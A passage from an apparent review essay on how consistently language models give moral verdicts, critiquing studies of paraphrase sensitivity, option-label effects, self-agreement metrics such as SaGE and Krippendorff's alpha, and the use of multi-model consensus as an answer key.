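Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own, although van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface flips as noise. They do so because the flip rate of 7.5% is below the 8.3% baseline for random variation, which is the share of original posts on which a model's three verdicts were not all the same. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a post counts towards the 8.3% if any of three runs disagrees, while the 7.5% comes from comparing one new run with the majority of three. If a model wavers between two verdicts, one more run on an unaltered post would differ from the majority only about a third to two-thirds as often as the three runs disagree. That is roughly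 3% to 5.5% of the time, which is less than 7.5%. For GPT-4.1, the flip rate was above the baseline even on the paper's own comparison, at 7.3% against 3.9%.

The 24.3% figure for point of view is harder to interpret. The original posts were already in the first person, so the "first-person" version kept the same speaker but removed Reddit's slang and replaced the forum's usual question, "Am I the asshole?", with "Am I at fault?" A person can be at fault for a small mistake without being an asshole. Both this version and the third-person version also came with new instructions and verdict labels. The first-person version flipped 21.3% of verdicts and the third-person version flipped 27.3%. Changing the instructions alone had flipped more than 22%, so much of the 24.3% may come from the question and the labels. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that rewrites meant to preserve the content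 can affect how deliberate an act seems, which may be morally relevant.

They are more cautious about the persuasion cues, because a changed verdict might be a reasonable response to new evidence. Adding that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Adding self-justification, which should have helped the narrator, raised it by 1.9 points. In one post, a narrator tries to dissuade their girlfriend from drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her severely anxious. The original ends by asking whether this was wrong, and the altered version ends, "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator.

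The paper describes the two versions as factually identical. The events are the same, but the narrator's attitude differs. Someone who worries about having been overbearing seems to respect the girlfriend's independence more than someone who has no doubts. A judge who cares about character could reasonably treat that as relevant, though it seems a weak reason to change the verdict on a conversation that has already happened.

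Models also flipped their verdicts more often in close cases. Across the altered stories, they changed about half of the verdicts that blamed no one or everyone, but only 8.9% of those that blamed the other party alone. In a close case, a slight difference in the evidence can change a careful judge's mind, so wrongly treating two versions of a story as equivalent does the most damage to the test there.

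### Contradictions in up to 78% of pairs

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in what models said as well as in their verdicts. They wrote nine prompts for each of four scenarios. Three appealed to duties and rules, three to the consequences for everyone's well-being, and three to the character of the person acting. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, all fairly small models, answered all 36 prompts. Human annotators and Gemini-based software agents together turned the answers into modal logic, a notation for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers then compared every pair of answers within each set of three.

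The highest reported contradiction rate is 78%, or 7 of 9 pairs, from the three models' answers to the duty-based prompts about one scenario. Across all scenarios, 19 of 108 pairs were contradictory, or about 18%.

In the scenario with the highest rate, a woman with late-stage dementia asks every morning where her husband is. He died five years ago, but her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One prompt says that this lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth, then asks, "Is this morally correct?" Another says that telling her the truth would put a rule before the duty to protect her, then asks the same question. "This" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second. A consistent judge who approves of the lie should therefore answer yes to the first and no to the second, so a change of verdict between these prompts is not a sign of inconsistency.

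The prompts could still reveal a contradiction, because a person who answers two different questions can make statements that cannot both be true. A model might say in one answer that lying is always wrong, for instance, and in the other that this lie is right. But the contradiction that Nokhiz and colleagues work through in detail is much weaker. In its first answer, Llama said that the rightness of the choice depends on motives and consequences. In its second, it said that rightness depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on the long-term effects. The researchers translated these as follows, where *M* means that the choice is morally correct, *B* that the decision rests on motives and consequences, and *C* that there is an obligation to do the weighing:

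*M* ⟺ *B* and *M* ⟺ *C*, therefore *B* ⟺ *C*

They count this as a conflict because *B* and *C* do not mean the same thing. But two statements contradict each other only if they cannot both be true, and these can both be true if *B* and *C* are both true or both false. The translation is also doubtful, because "depends on" does not mean "if and only if", and *M* means that lying is right in one answer but that telling the truth is right in the other. In ordinary English, both answers say that the lie may be compassionate and that the circumstances matter.

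The prompts about consequences have a different problem, which is that they change facts a utilitarian should respond to. In one scenario, a manager must divide money between busy library branches and small ones. In one prompt, funding the small branches would do the most good, while in another, dividing the money evenly would reduce total library use. Nokhiz and colleagues themselves suggest that the models may have been adjusting to the benefits implied by each prompt.

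The prompts therefore differ too much for a change of verdict to count as an error, and the worked example does not show a contradiction of the stricter kind. The models may well contradict themselves, but the 78% figure is weak evidence that they do. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have introduced unintended cues and that the translation into logic can lose nuance. A better test would keep the act and the facts the same and vary only the wording.

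### Verdicts that should have changed

A model can also fail by keeping its verdict when a relevant fact changes. Suppose a woman reads her sister's letters with her sister's permission, and a researcher changes "with" to "without". The verdict should change from permissible to impermissible, unless there is some special excuse. The number of words changed doesn't determine whether the verdict should change. A model that responds only to the general topic, reading someone's letters, would pass a paraphrase test but fail this one, so developers who selected models for invariance alone could end up favouring it.

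Directional tests solve this problem and also catch the reversed judge. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations that other researchers had used to test language software. The most common required the output to stay the same, and the second most common required it to change. Some also specified the direction of the change. For example, adding emphatic adverbs to a film review should make its rating stronger. In a moral test, researchers can remove someone's consent, increase the harm or make an accident deliberate, and check that the verdict does not become more favourable. If the new fact is decisive, they can require the verdict to change.

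It helps to report two error rates together: how often the verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed, and how often it stays the same when a decisive fact has changed. The constant judge, which calls everything permissible, scores 0% on the first and, if every decisive change makes a permissible act impermissible, 100% on the second. Kilov and colleagues add a useful condition for measuring the first rate. The irrelevant material must be capable of influencing a model, because an unchanged verdict after a trivial change is little evidence of good judgment.

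A directional test needs a stronger premise than an invariance test, because researchers must say both that a fact matters and which way it should push the verdict. This is easy for the letters and hard for many other changes. Sauter and Schirmer took dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule and changed them in three ways: spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the suffering more vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer do not treat every such shift as an improvement. They suggest that a legal assistant might need to be less sensitive to context than a personal one.

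Sauter and Schirmer's vivid descriptions also show how the two kinds of test can overlap. A phrase such as "terrified screams" makes suffering easier to imagine but is not meant to change the outcome. They class this emotional emphasis as morally relevant because it affects human judgment. A utilitarian who had already counted the suffering would expect the same verdict with or without the phrase, and would use the pair of stories as an invariance test.

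Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, applied the directional idea to social pressure. They gave nine models factual questions and moral questions from ETHICS, each with two options, then added a note saying that experts or a majority of respondents favoured one of them. The note was "helpful" if it pointed to the answer in the dataset and "misleading" if it pointed to the other. This gives two rates:

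- the beneficial rate, which is how often a model abandons a wrong answer after a helpful note;
- the harmful rate, which is how often it abandons a correct answer after a misleading note.

The ratio of the first to the second is above 1 if the model accepts good corrections more readily than bad ones. With strongly worded notes, the average ratio was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models follow moral pressure regardless of its direction. "Correct" here means matching the ETHICS labels, which they use as a working standard without claiming that the labels are moral truths.

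The result is less informative than it looks, because the models matched only 50.3% of the moral labels before any pressure, no better than guessing. Both rates cover cases where the note contradicts the model's first answer. If the labels are unrelated to how a model judges the items, sorting those answers into "correct" and "wrong" is like sorting them at random, and the model should abandon both groups equally often. The ratio would then be near 1 even for a model that handled pressure sensibly. Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on items where at least seven models had given the same first answer, but they did not require that answer to match the label, so the problem remains. The low accuracy is also odd, because labels from a small Llama model agreed with ETHICS on 86% of everyday moral items in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment. The two-option format may have made the questions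 or labels unclear.

The strongly worded notes reversed about 37% of the models' moral answers on average, a figure that does not depend on the labels. The rate was about 14% for GPT-4o and 65% for GPT-4o-mini. Whether 37% is too high depends on how much weight an endorsement deserves. A respected adviser who explains an objection may give someone a good reason to change their mind, but these notes named no expert and gave no argument, so they provided very little reason to change a moral verdict.

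## How far models agree with themselves

A model agrees with itself on a moral question if it gives the same verdict each time someone asks. Researchers may repeat the question word for word, reorder or relabel its options, rephrase it, or translate it. Let *S* be a set of ways to present one question. The model's self-agreement over *S* is the probability that two presentations drawn from *S* get the same verdict. A score means little unless researchers say what *S* contains, because a model can agree with itself almost perfectly when the question is repeated word for word but poorly when the options are reordered.

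A model can legitimately serve as its own reference when researchers measure how far it agrees with itself. They are only comparing two of its answers, so neither has to be right or resemble anyone else's. This avoids the circularity that worries Clausen and colleagues, which arises when a model's label stands in for people's judgments or for the right answer. The circularity can return if another language model has to interpret free-text answers before researchers can compare them.

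### Measures of self-agreement

Two papers can report quite different figures for the same behaviour because they measure consistency differently. Suppose a researcher asks a model five times whether someone may read a partner's messages, and the model answers "impermissible" four times and "permissible" once. Some researchers report the share of pairs of answers that match, which is 60% here because six of the ten pairs match. Others report the share of answers that match the most common one, which is 80%. Others count the questions on which all the answers were identical, which would exclude this one.

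Normalized entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the possible verdicts. If there are *K* possible verdicts and the model gives verdict *k* in a share *p*ₖ of its answers, the formula is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *K*

*H* is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all the possible verdicts. For the five answers above, *H* is 0.72 if there are two possible verdicts, but it would be 0.31 if there were five and the model still used only two. Entropies are therefore hard to compare between tests with different numbers of options.

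Researchers can present each dilemma twice, reversing the order of the two acts the second time. The flip rate is the share of dilemmas on which the model changes its choice. If a model picks the same act both times on 70 of 100 dilemmas and picks whichever act comes first on the other 30, its flip rate is 30%. Choosing at random would give about 50%, and always picking the first act listed would give 100%, so a rate well above 50% suggests that position influences the choice.

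A model that gives nearly every question the same verdict will often match itself for that reason alone. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the share of pairs that don't match, and *D*ₑ is the share that wouldn't match if the model's verdicts were shuffled among the questions. If a model calls 90% of acts impermissible and matches its own earlier verdict on 90% of questions, shuffled verdicts would match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so *α* = 1 − 0.10/0.18 ≈ 0.44. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

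### SaGE

These measures need verdicts that a computer can count. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, proposed a measure for answers in ordinary prose, called Semantic Graph Entropy. It has five steps:

1. A language model, Vicuna-13B, writes five rewordings of a moral question, and a quality score filters out poor ones.
2. The model under test answers each version.
3. A language model condenses each question and answer into a "rule of thumb", a short principle such as "You should report theft."
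4. Another program turns each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings are close together, and measures the distance between every two rules.
5. A formula combines the distances into one score, which is higher when the rules are closer.

The printed equations use similarities where an earlier version, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models*, uses distances. Taken literally, they don't give identical rules a score of 1. The version in distances does, and with the later paper's division by log *n* it is:

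SaGE = 1 − *D* × (−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *n*

Here *n* is the number of rules and *D* is the average distance between two of them. Rule *i*'s share of the total distance, *p*ᵢ, is the sum of its distances to the other rules divided by the total of these sums over all the rules.

Suppose three versions of a question about a thieving colleague produce the rules "You should report theft", the same rule again, and "You should be loyal to colleagues". The first two are at distance 0 from each other and 0.6 from the third, so the average distance *D* is 0.4. Each rule's distances to the other two add up to 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2, which are shares of ¼, ¼ and ½ of the total. The entropy of those shares, divided by log 3, is 0.95, and the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62. Subtracting the average distance from 1 would have given 0.60, so the entropy changes little here. It makes the score slightly higher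 when one rule is an outlier than when the rules are evenly scattered with the same average distance.

Bonagiri and colleagues applied SaGE to 10,000 questions and 11 models, the largest of which was GPT-4. The highest score was 0.681, and they concluded that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent. The score also falls when a model gives the same verdict for different reasons, for example if it says that breaking a promise is wrong because it hurts a friend, and later that it is wrong because promises are binding. A score of 0.681 therefore does not mean that a third of the verdicts changed. The practical maximum is also below 1, because the reworded questions themselves, which are supposed to mean the same thing, scored only 0.860 in the earlier version.

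The ranking of the models is also unclear. The earlier version reports 0.681 for GPT-4 and 0.641 for GPT-3.5, while the later one swaps the two numbers. These scores are for full answers. When Bonagiri and colleagues scored the rules of thumb, as they recommend, Llama 2 13B scored highest, at 0.575. Scores for rules correlated slightly better with human annotators' judgments of whether two answers meant the same (0.59, against 0.56 for full answers), but any inconsistency in the model that writes the rules lowers the score of the model being tested.

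The most useful result may be from a smaller test on 500 questions, which varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. As the temperature rose, consistency fell when a question was repeated in identical words but hardly changed when it was reworded. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a model repeat itself without making it much less sensitive to wording, so a perfect score for identical repeats at zero temperature shows very little. Telling GPT-3.5 to follow a particular rule written by people did help, raising its score from 0.438 to 0.548.

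### Models compared with people

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion in the same year. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They then measured four kinds of consistency:

- between paraphrases of a question;
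- between multiple-choice and open-ended answers to it;
- between translations of it;
- between different questions on the same topic.

The first three are forms of self-agreement. The fourth is looser, because a person can oppose euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal.

Large models, with at least 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), were relatively consistent on all four. Moore and colleagues also gave the controversial American questions to 165 people, of whom 84 answered related questions and 81 answered paraphrases. The large models were at least as consistent as these people. On related questions, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3, on a scale where 0 is no change and about 0.46 is a complete reversal. Like the people, this model was less consistent on some topics than others, scoring about 0.4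 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

The scale complicates the comparison with people. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability a model gave each option and measured how much these probabilities changed. A model that split its probability evenly between support and opposition every time would therefore count as perfectly consistent, although it never took a side. People could only pick an answer, so someone who leaned slightly towards support on one question and slightly towards opposition on the next would register a complete reversal, while a model that did the same would register almost no change.

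This may also help explain the surprising result that base models, which have not yet been trained into chat assistants, were generally more consistent than the chat versions. A base model with weak leanings on everything would score well on consistency. Moore and colleagues leave the cause open, and describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for the behaviour people want from a model.

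### Stable judges who disagree

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, tested the simplest form of self-agreement, whether a model gives the same verdict when it judges the same post again. They gave seven models 10,826 posts from the Reddit forum they later used for their perturbation study, and each model chose among the forum's five verdicts. Most models judged every post three times under identical conditions, but GPT-4 judged each post twice because of the cost.

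Claude Haiku had the highest self-agreement, with an alpha of 0.89, followed by GPT-4 at 0.85. Mistral 7B, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 were between 0.60 and 0.71, while Gemma 7B had 0.41 and Llama 2 7B had 0.37. Agreement between different models was much lower. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are from the same company, had an alpha of only 0.31 with each other, and Mistral and Llama 2 agreed with every other model less often than expected by chance.

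In one post, the narrator's socially anxious sister wanted the narrator to buy her an emergency contraceptive, but the narrator told her to go in and ask for it herself. Two models blamed the narrator, two blamed the sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both.

The chance correction matters a good deal in these figures because PaLM 2 blamed the other party in 88% of the posts, while Mistral spread its verdicts over all five options. The alphas and published frequencies imply that PaLM 2 repeated its own verdict about 92% of the time and Mistral about 80%, even though Mistral has the higher alpha (0.71 against 0.65). PaLM 2 therefore looks more likely to give a user the same answer again, while Mistral looks more reliable at telling one dispute from another.

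Claude Haiku and Mistral each gave fairly stable verdicts but disagreed with each other systematically. If each dispute has a single right verdict, at least one of them often repeated a wrong one.

### From "Case 1" to "(A)"

Unlike Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who kept the question fixed, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed its format in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They began with an experiment in which Takemoto gave language models the Moral Machine's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare, with the two outcomes labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg reproduced Takemoto's results for Llama 2 7B, then relabelled the outcomes "(A)" and "(B)". The model now nearly always chose (B) or gave no usable answer. Its apparent preferences on the experiment's nine factors, which included age, sex and the number of people saved, almost entirely reversed.

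A model that always chose (B) should have shown no preferences, so Oh and Demberg looked for a fault in the scenarios. They found that Case 1 spared the larger group 6,256 times, and Case 2 only 2,086 times. Case 1 also spared pets, old people and men about three times as often as Case 2 did. A model that ignored the stories and always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to favor larger groups, pets, old people and men because of how the researcher had arranged the options.

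Oh and Demberg generated balanced scenarios and repeated the test with four models. Changing only the labels changed 53% of Llama 2 7B's choices, 38% of Mistral 7B's, 36% of Llama 3 8B's and 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Swapping the order of the outcomes changed 19% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices and 78% of Mistral's, far more than the 50% expected from random choices. The models ran with some randomness, so some choices would change even if the identical question were asked twice. The figures don't subtract those changes, so they may somewhat overstate the effect of labels and order.

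Across all 16 formats, Llama 3.1 70B made the same choice in only 12.6% of scenarios, and the other three models did so in 1.3% or fewer. This is a severe test, because if each of the 15 alternative formats independently changed a fifth of the choices, only 3.5% would stay the same across all 16.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in such dilemmas. To rule out the possibility that the models simply couldn't follow the task, they asked them to choose between killing people and sparing them. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time on average with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters.

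But Oh and Demberg's own breakdown suggests some of the inconsistency is harmless. When the groups differed only in whether they were humans or pets, Llama 3.1 70B made the same choice in all three formats compared 84% of the time on average. When they differed only in sex, the figure was 30%, close to the 25% expected by chance. Many people would say sex shouldn't matter here, so switching between the groups may be as acceptable as saving either of the two drowning strangers. The larger Llama 2 13B usually replied that it could not choose. Oh and Demberg consider this the better response, but they had to exclude the model because it gave too few usable answers.

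### Instant and thinking modes

The models discussed so far are all at least a generation old. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models released by April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each judged 100 scenarios three times in an instant mode and three times in a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers. Depending on the model and mode, the verdict varied across the three repeats for 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

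Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings. Every model gave both wordings the same verdict in at least nine of the ten, for a score of 0.90 to 1.00. Madur had expected rewording to change a meaningful number of verdicts and rejected that hypothesis. Ten pairs are too few to support much of a conclusion, as Madur acknowledges by giving each score a margin of about 0.20 either way. A model that changed its verdict on one pair in ten would still have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of a perfect score. The results make it unlikely that these models change their verdicts on half of all paraphrases, but they can't distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 15%.

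Turning on the thinking mode changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Claude averaged 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer and Qwen averaged 2,639, so Claude's verdicts may have changed so rarely only because it barely used the mode.

Madur also asked each model which ethical theory its answer relied on. For every model, this label changed between the modes more often than the verdict did, on 9% to 19% of scenarios. A model can therefore give the same verdict about what is permissible but a different reason for it.

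### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonagiri and colleagues | 11, up to GPT-4 | Wording | SaGE of 0.681 at best |
| Moore and colleagues | Large models of 2023–24 | Wording, answer format, language or related question | Relatively consistent |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Seven, up to GPT-4 | Nothing | Alpha of 0.37 to 0.89 |
| Oh and Demberg | Four Llama and Mistral models | Option labels | 20% to 53% of choices changed |
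| Madur | Five models of 2025–26 | Wording | 90% to 100% of ten pairs matched |

The difference is partly due to newer and larger models. New labels changed 53% of choices in the smallest Llama model that Oh and Demberg tested and 20% in the largest. In Moore and colleagues' study, smaller models tended to favour options in certain positions, while the larger ones did not.

How consistent a model appears also depends on the measure, so two studies can reach different results for GPT-4 without conflicting. Bonagiri and colleagues found it inconsistent when they reworded questions and compared whole answers, while Sachdeva and van Nuenen found it highly consistent when they repeated identical questions and compared one-word verdicts.

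The choice of questions probably matters just as much. Llama 3 70B was fairly consistent on Moore and colleagues' survey questions, but its close successor changed a fifth of its choices in Oh and Demberg's crash scenarios, where the two groups often differed in several ways at once. Many of Madur's scenarios are textbook cases such as the trolley problem, and all five models gave the same instant-mode verdict on 79 of the 100. Madur points out that the models may have memorised the usual answers. A model can easily repeat a memorised answer, so high self-agreement on famous dilemmas is a poor guide to self-agreement on unfamiliar ones.

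The studies also range in size from ten pairs to 50,000 scenarios. The ten-pair study used the newest models, so these studies provide little precise evidence about how current models respond to rewording.

### Abstract values and concrete cases

A model may also answer each of two questionnaires consistently without its answers to one predicting its answers to the other. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now long outdated, two questionnaires that psychologists use to study values such as care, fairness and loyalty. In one, respondents rate how much abstract considerations, such as whether someone acted unfairly, matter to their moral judgments. In the other, they rate how wrong particular acts are, such as copying a classmate's answers in an exam. Each model completed both questionnaires up to 200 times.

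Nunes and colleagues measured consistency within each questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when answers to items about the same value rise and fall together across respondents. They counted each run of a model as a respondent. The average alpha was 0.81 on the abstract questionnaire and 0.72 on the concrete one for GPT-4, 0.46 and 0.91 for Claude, and 0.74 and 0.87 for people.

Nunes and colleagues then tried to predict the concrete ratings from the abstract ones. In people, the abstract ratings explained between 17% and 38% of the variation in the concrete ratings. In the models, they explained about 10% at most and usually less than 8%, and the rating of a value in one questionnaire seldom predicted the rating of the same value in the other. The researchers conclude that the models behaved as hypocrites.

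That conclusion goes further than the statistics allow, because both depend on differences between respondents. People differ in their values, so someone who cares more than average about loyalty can also judge disloyal acts more harshly than average. But two hundred runs of one model differ mainly by chance. If a model rated fairness as extremely important and every case of cheating as extremely wrong in every run, it would be perfectly coherent, but its abstract scores would explain none of the variation in its judgments because those judgments would not vary.

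Something close to this happened with Claude, which gave the same answer to all 30 items of the abstract questionnaire in every run where that questionnaire came first. Nunes and colleagues attribute Claude's low alpha of 0.46 to this, but the identical answers also weaken the charge of hypocrisy. A direct test would compare the levels of the answers to see whether a model that rates fairness as highly relevant also rates unfair acts as seriously wrong.

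Even so, the study shows why agreement within one set of questions can't be assumed to extend to another. The less similar two questions are, the more differently a model may treat them, and the harder it is to say that it should treat them alike. Whether questionnaire scores predict what a model does is a separate question.

### What a self-agreement score permits

High self-agreement lets researchers claim that a model has a stable disposition on items like the ones tested. They can then compare its answers with a human panel's, for instance, and expect similar results if someone repeats the work. Low self-agreement makes such a comparison hard to interpret. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the model's usual verdict always matches the panel's majority, but each answer has a 20% chance of differing from the usual one. Researchers who ask each question once will find about 80%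 agreement, and they can't tell from that figure whether the model judges some questions differently from the panel or just answers inconsistently.

A model's answers may also be stable for reasons unrelated to morality. One version of OLMo, another model that Oh and Demberg tested, chose "Case 2" in 99% of 50,000 balanced scenarios. Had the questions been repeated in the same format, its verdicts would have matched at least 98% of the time. Reversing the options would show that most of this stability came from picking the second one. Identical repeats are therefore a poor test on their own, and researchers need to vary the order and labels of the options before they attribute a stable answer to the content of a dilemma.

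When a model has low self-agreement, its answer to a single prompt can't support a claim about its values. Oh and Demberg reproduced Takemoto's findings for Llama 2 7B almost exactly, but the preferences appeared only with one arrangement of labels and options. Researchers can still report how often a model gives each verdict across a range of formats. If it favours humans over pets in nearly all of them but has no consistent preference between men and women, both facts describe the model better than its answer to any one prompt.

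## Agreement among several models as a reference

Claude Haiku and Mistral each judged Reddit disputes fairly consistently, but they often disagreed with each other. Researchers who have verdicts from several models can combine them into a consensus label and score each model against it, which costs far less than recruiting people. Whether the consensus can serve as an answer key depends on why the models agree.

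### Making a consensus label

The simplest method is a majority vote. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses the majority vote of eleven language models to approximate ground truth in content analysis, where researchers sort texts into categories. The argument for voting comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority is right more often than a typical voter, and adding voters makes it more likely to be right. For example, if three independent voters are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time.

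A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to weight raters without knowing the right answers. Their problem was patient records, in which observers make errors and the patient's true response is unavailable. The method estimates the true answers and the raters' reliability together:

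1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the true answers.
2. Compare each rater with the current guess to estimate how often that rater errs, and in which direction.
3. Work out the probability of each possible true answer again, giving more weight to the raters who now look more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time calls an act permissible, while two raters who are each right 70% of the time call it impermissible. If both verdicts were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "permissible" are 0.9/0.1 to (0.7/0.3)², or 9 to 5.4. "Permissible" is therefore 62% likely to be correct, although the majority chose "impermissible". Multiplying the two weaker raters' odds together assumes that they err independently.

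The method can work well. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to nine small language models on a benchmark of 1,560 questions. Weights inferred from agreement alone did about as well as weights fitted to the correct answers, and the combined answers beat the best single model. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) uses another version to combine human annotators' labels of moral content in tweets and Reddit comments. The formula summarises the labels it is given, so the result is a human reference when people supply them but not when language models do.

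### What disagreement proves

If every question has one right answer, two models that disagree on a question can't both be right. Suppose two models disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One of them is wrong on each of the 30, so they make at least 30 errors in 200 answers, and their mean accuracy is at most 85%. Two models that always agree could both be right on every question, on none, or on any number in between. The same arithmetic applies to a single model that contradicts itself.

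*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm based on this principle. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every judge should meet. A program then checks whether any answer key would let all the judges meet it, and sounds the alarm if none would. The alarm would sound for the two models that disagree on 30 items if the user required 90% accuracy from each.

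Corrada-Emmanuel's main example uses 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader sees two chatbot answers and chooses A, B or a tie. The benchmark's creators, counted as one grader, chose A five times, B ten times and a tie ten times. GPT-4 chose A four times, B 18 times and a tie three times.

Suppose the user requires each grader to be right on at least 70% of the items of each kind. GPT-4 chose A only four times, so the key can contain at most five A's, since four out of six is only 67%. The authors chose B ten times, so the key can contain at most 14 B's, and GPT-4 chose a tie three times, so it can contain at most four ties. These limits add up to 23 items, but there are 25, so no key satisfies the requirement. At least one grader must therefore fall short of it, though the alarm does not show which one.

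A longer paper, Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), reports a much lower threshold for this example, with any requirement above 46% setting off the alarm. The counts do not support that figure. If the key has six A's, 15 B's and four ties, both graders can be right on at least two-thirds of the items of each kind, so the alarm should sound only for requirements above two-thirds. This error in the example does not affect the logic.

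The alarm can signal a failure, but no pattern of agreement can show that judges meet a requirement. If both graders had given the same 25 grades, those grades could still all be right or all be wrong, depending on the answer key. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the device to a smoke alarm, which signals trouble without finding its cause.

Corrada-Emmanuel also notes that the test may have no correct answer key, which is a serious possibility in ethics. In that case, the alarm would show only that at least one of the two models fails the requirement under any moral theory that gives each item a single verdict.

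### What agreement leaves open

To infer accuracy from agreement, researchers have to assume something about how the models err. Suppose any two of three models agree on 82% of yes-or-no items. Assume that their errors are independent and symmetric, meaning that a model errs equally often whether the right answer is yes or no. Two models with accuracies *a* and *b* agree when both are right or both are wrong:

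*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 0.82

Three models form three pairs, which gives three equations for their three unknown accuracies. The accuracies turn out to be equal, so *a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.82, and *a* is either 90% or 10%.

The answers alone can't distinguish raters who are 90% accurate from raters who are 10% accurate. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) describe this symmetry in their own method in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. If every true answer is reversed and every error rate *e* is replaced with 1 − *e*, the observed answers fit just as well. Logical links between questions can sometimes show which solution is correct. Otherwise, the method relies on the assumption that most raters do better than chance. Its accuracy estimates came within a few percentage points of the truth on four datasets.

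The assumption that models do better than chance is reasonable when the question is whether a phrase names a city or an animal. On moral questions, "better than chance" means better by some standard of what is right. The models that Kim and Flanigan tested matched the moral labels in ETHICS no better than guessing, and models might do even worse when judged by a moral theory that few of their training texts support.

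Dropping the assumption of independence causes more trouble. Suppose all three models copy one source, which is right on 60% of items, and each departs from it at random on 10% of items. Two models agree when both follow the source or both depart from it, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. But each model is right on only 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of items, because it must either follow the source when the source is right or depart from it when the source is wrong.

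| How the answers arise | Agreement between two models | Accuracy of each model | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, better than chance | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| Independent errors, worse than chance | 82% | 10% | 3% |
| Copies of a source that is right 60% of the time | 82% | 58% | 59% |

More items would not help distinguish the copying models from the accurate ones. As long as "yes" is the source's answer as often as it is the correct answer, every pattern of answers is equally common in both cases. Dawid and Skene's method would rate each model 90% reliable either way. It measures how closely the models follow whatever they have in common, which could be the truth, a prejudice, or the most frequent opinions in their training text.

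### Models that err together

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among independent judges would be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common.

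Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

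*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. When *ρ* is 0.39, nine judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

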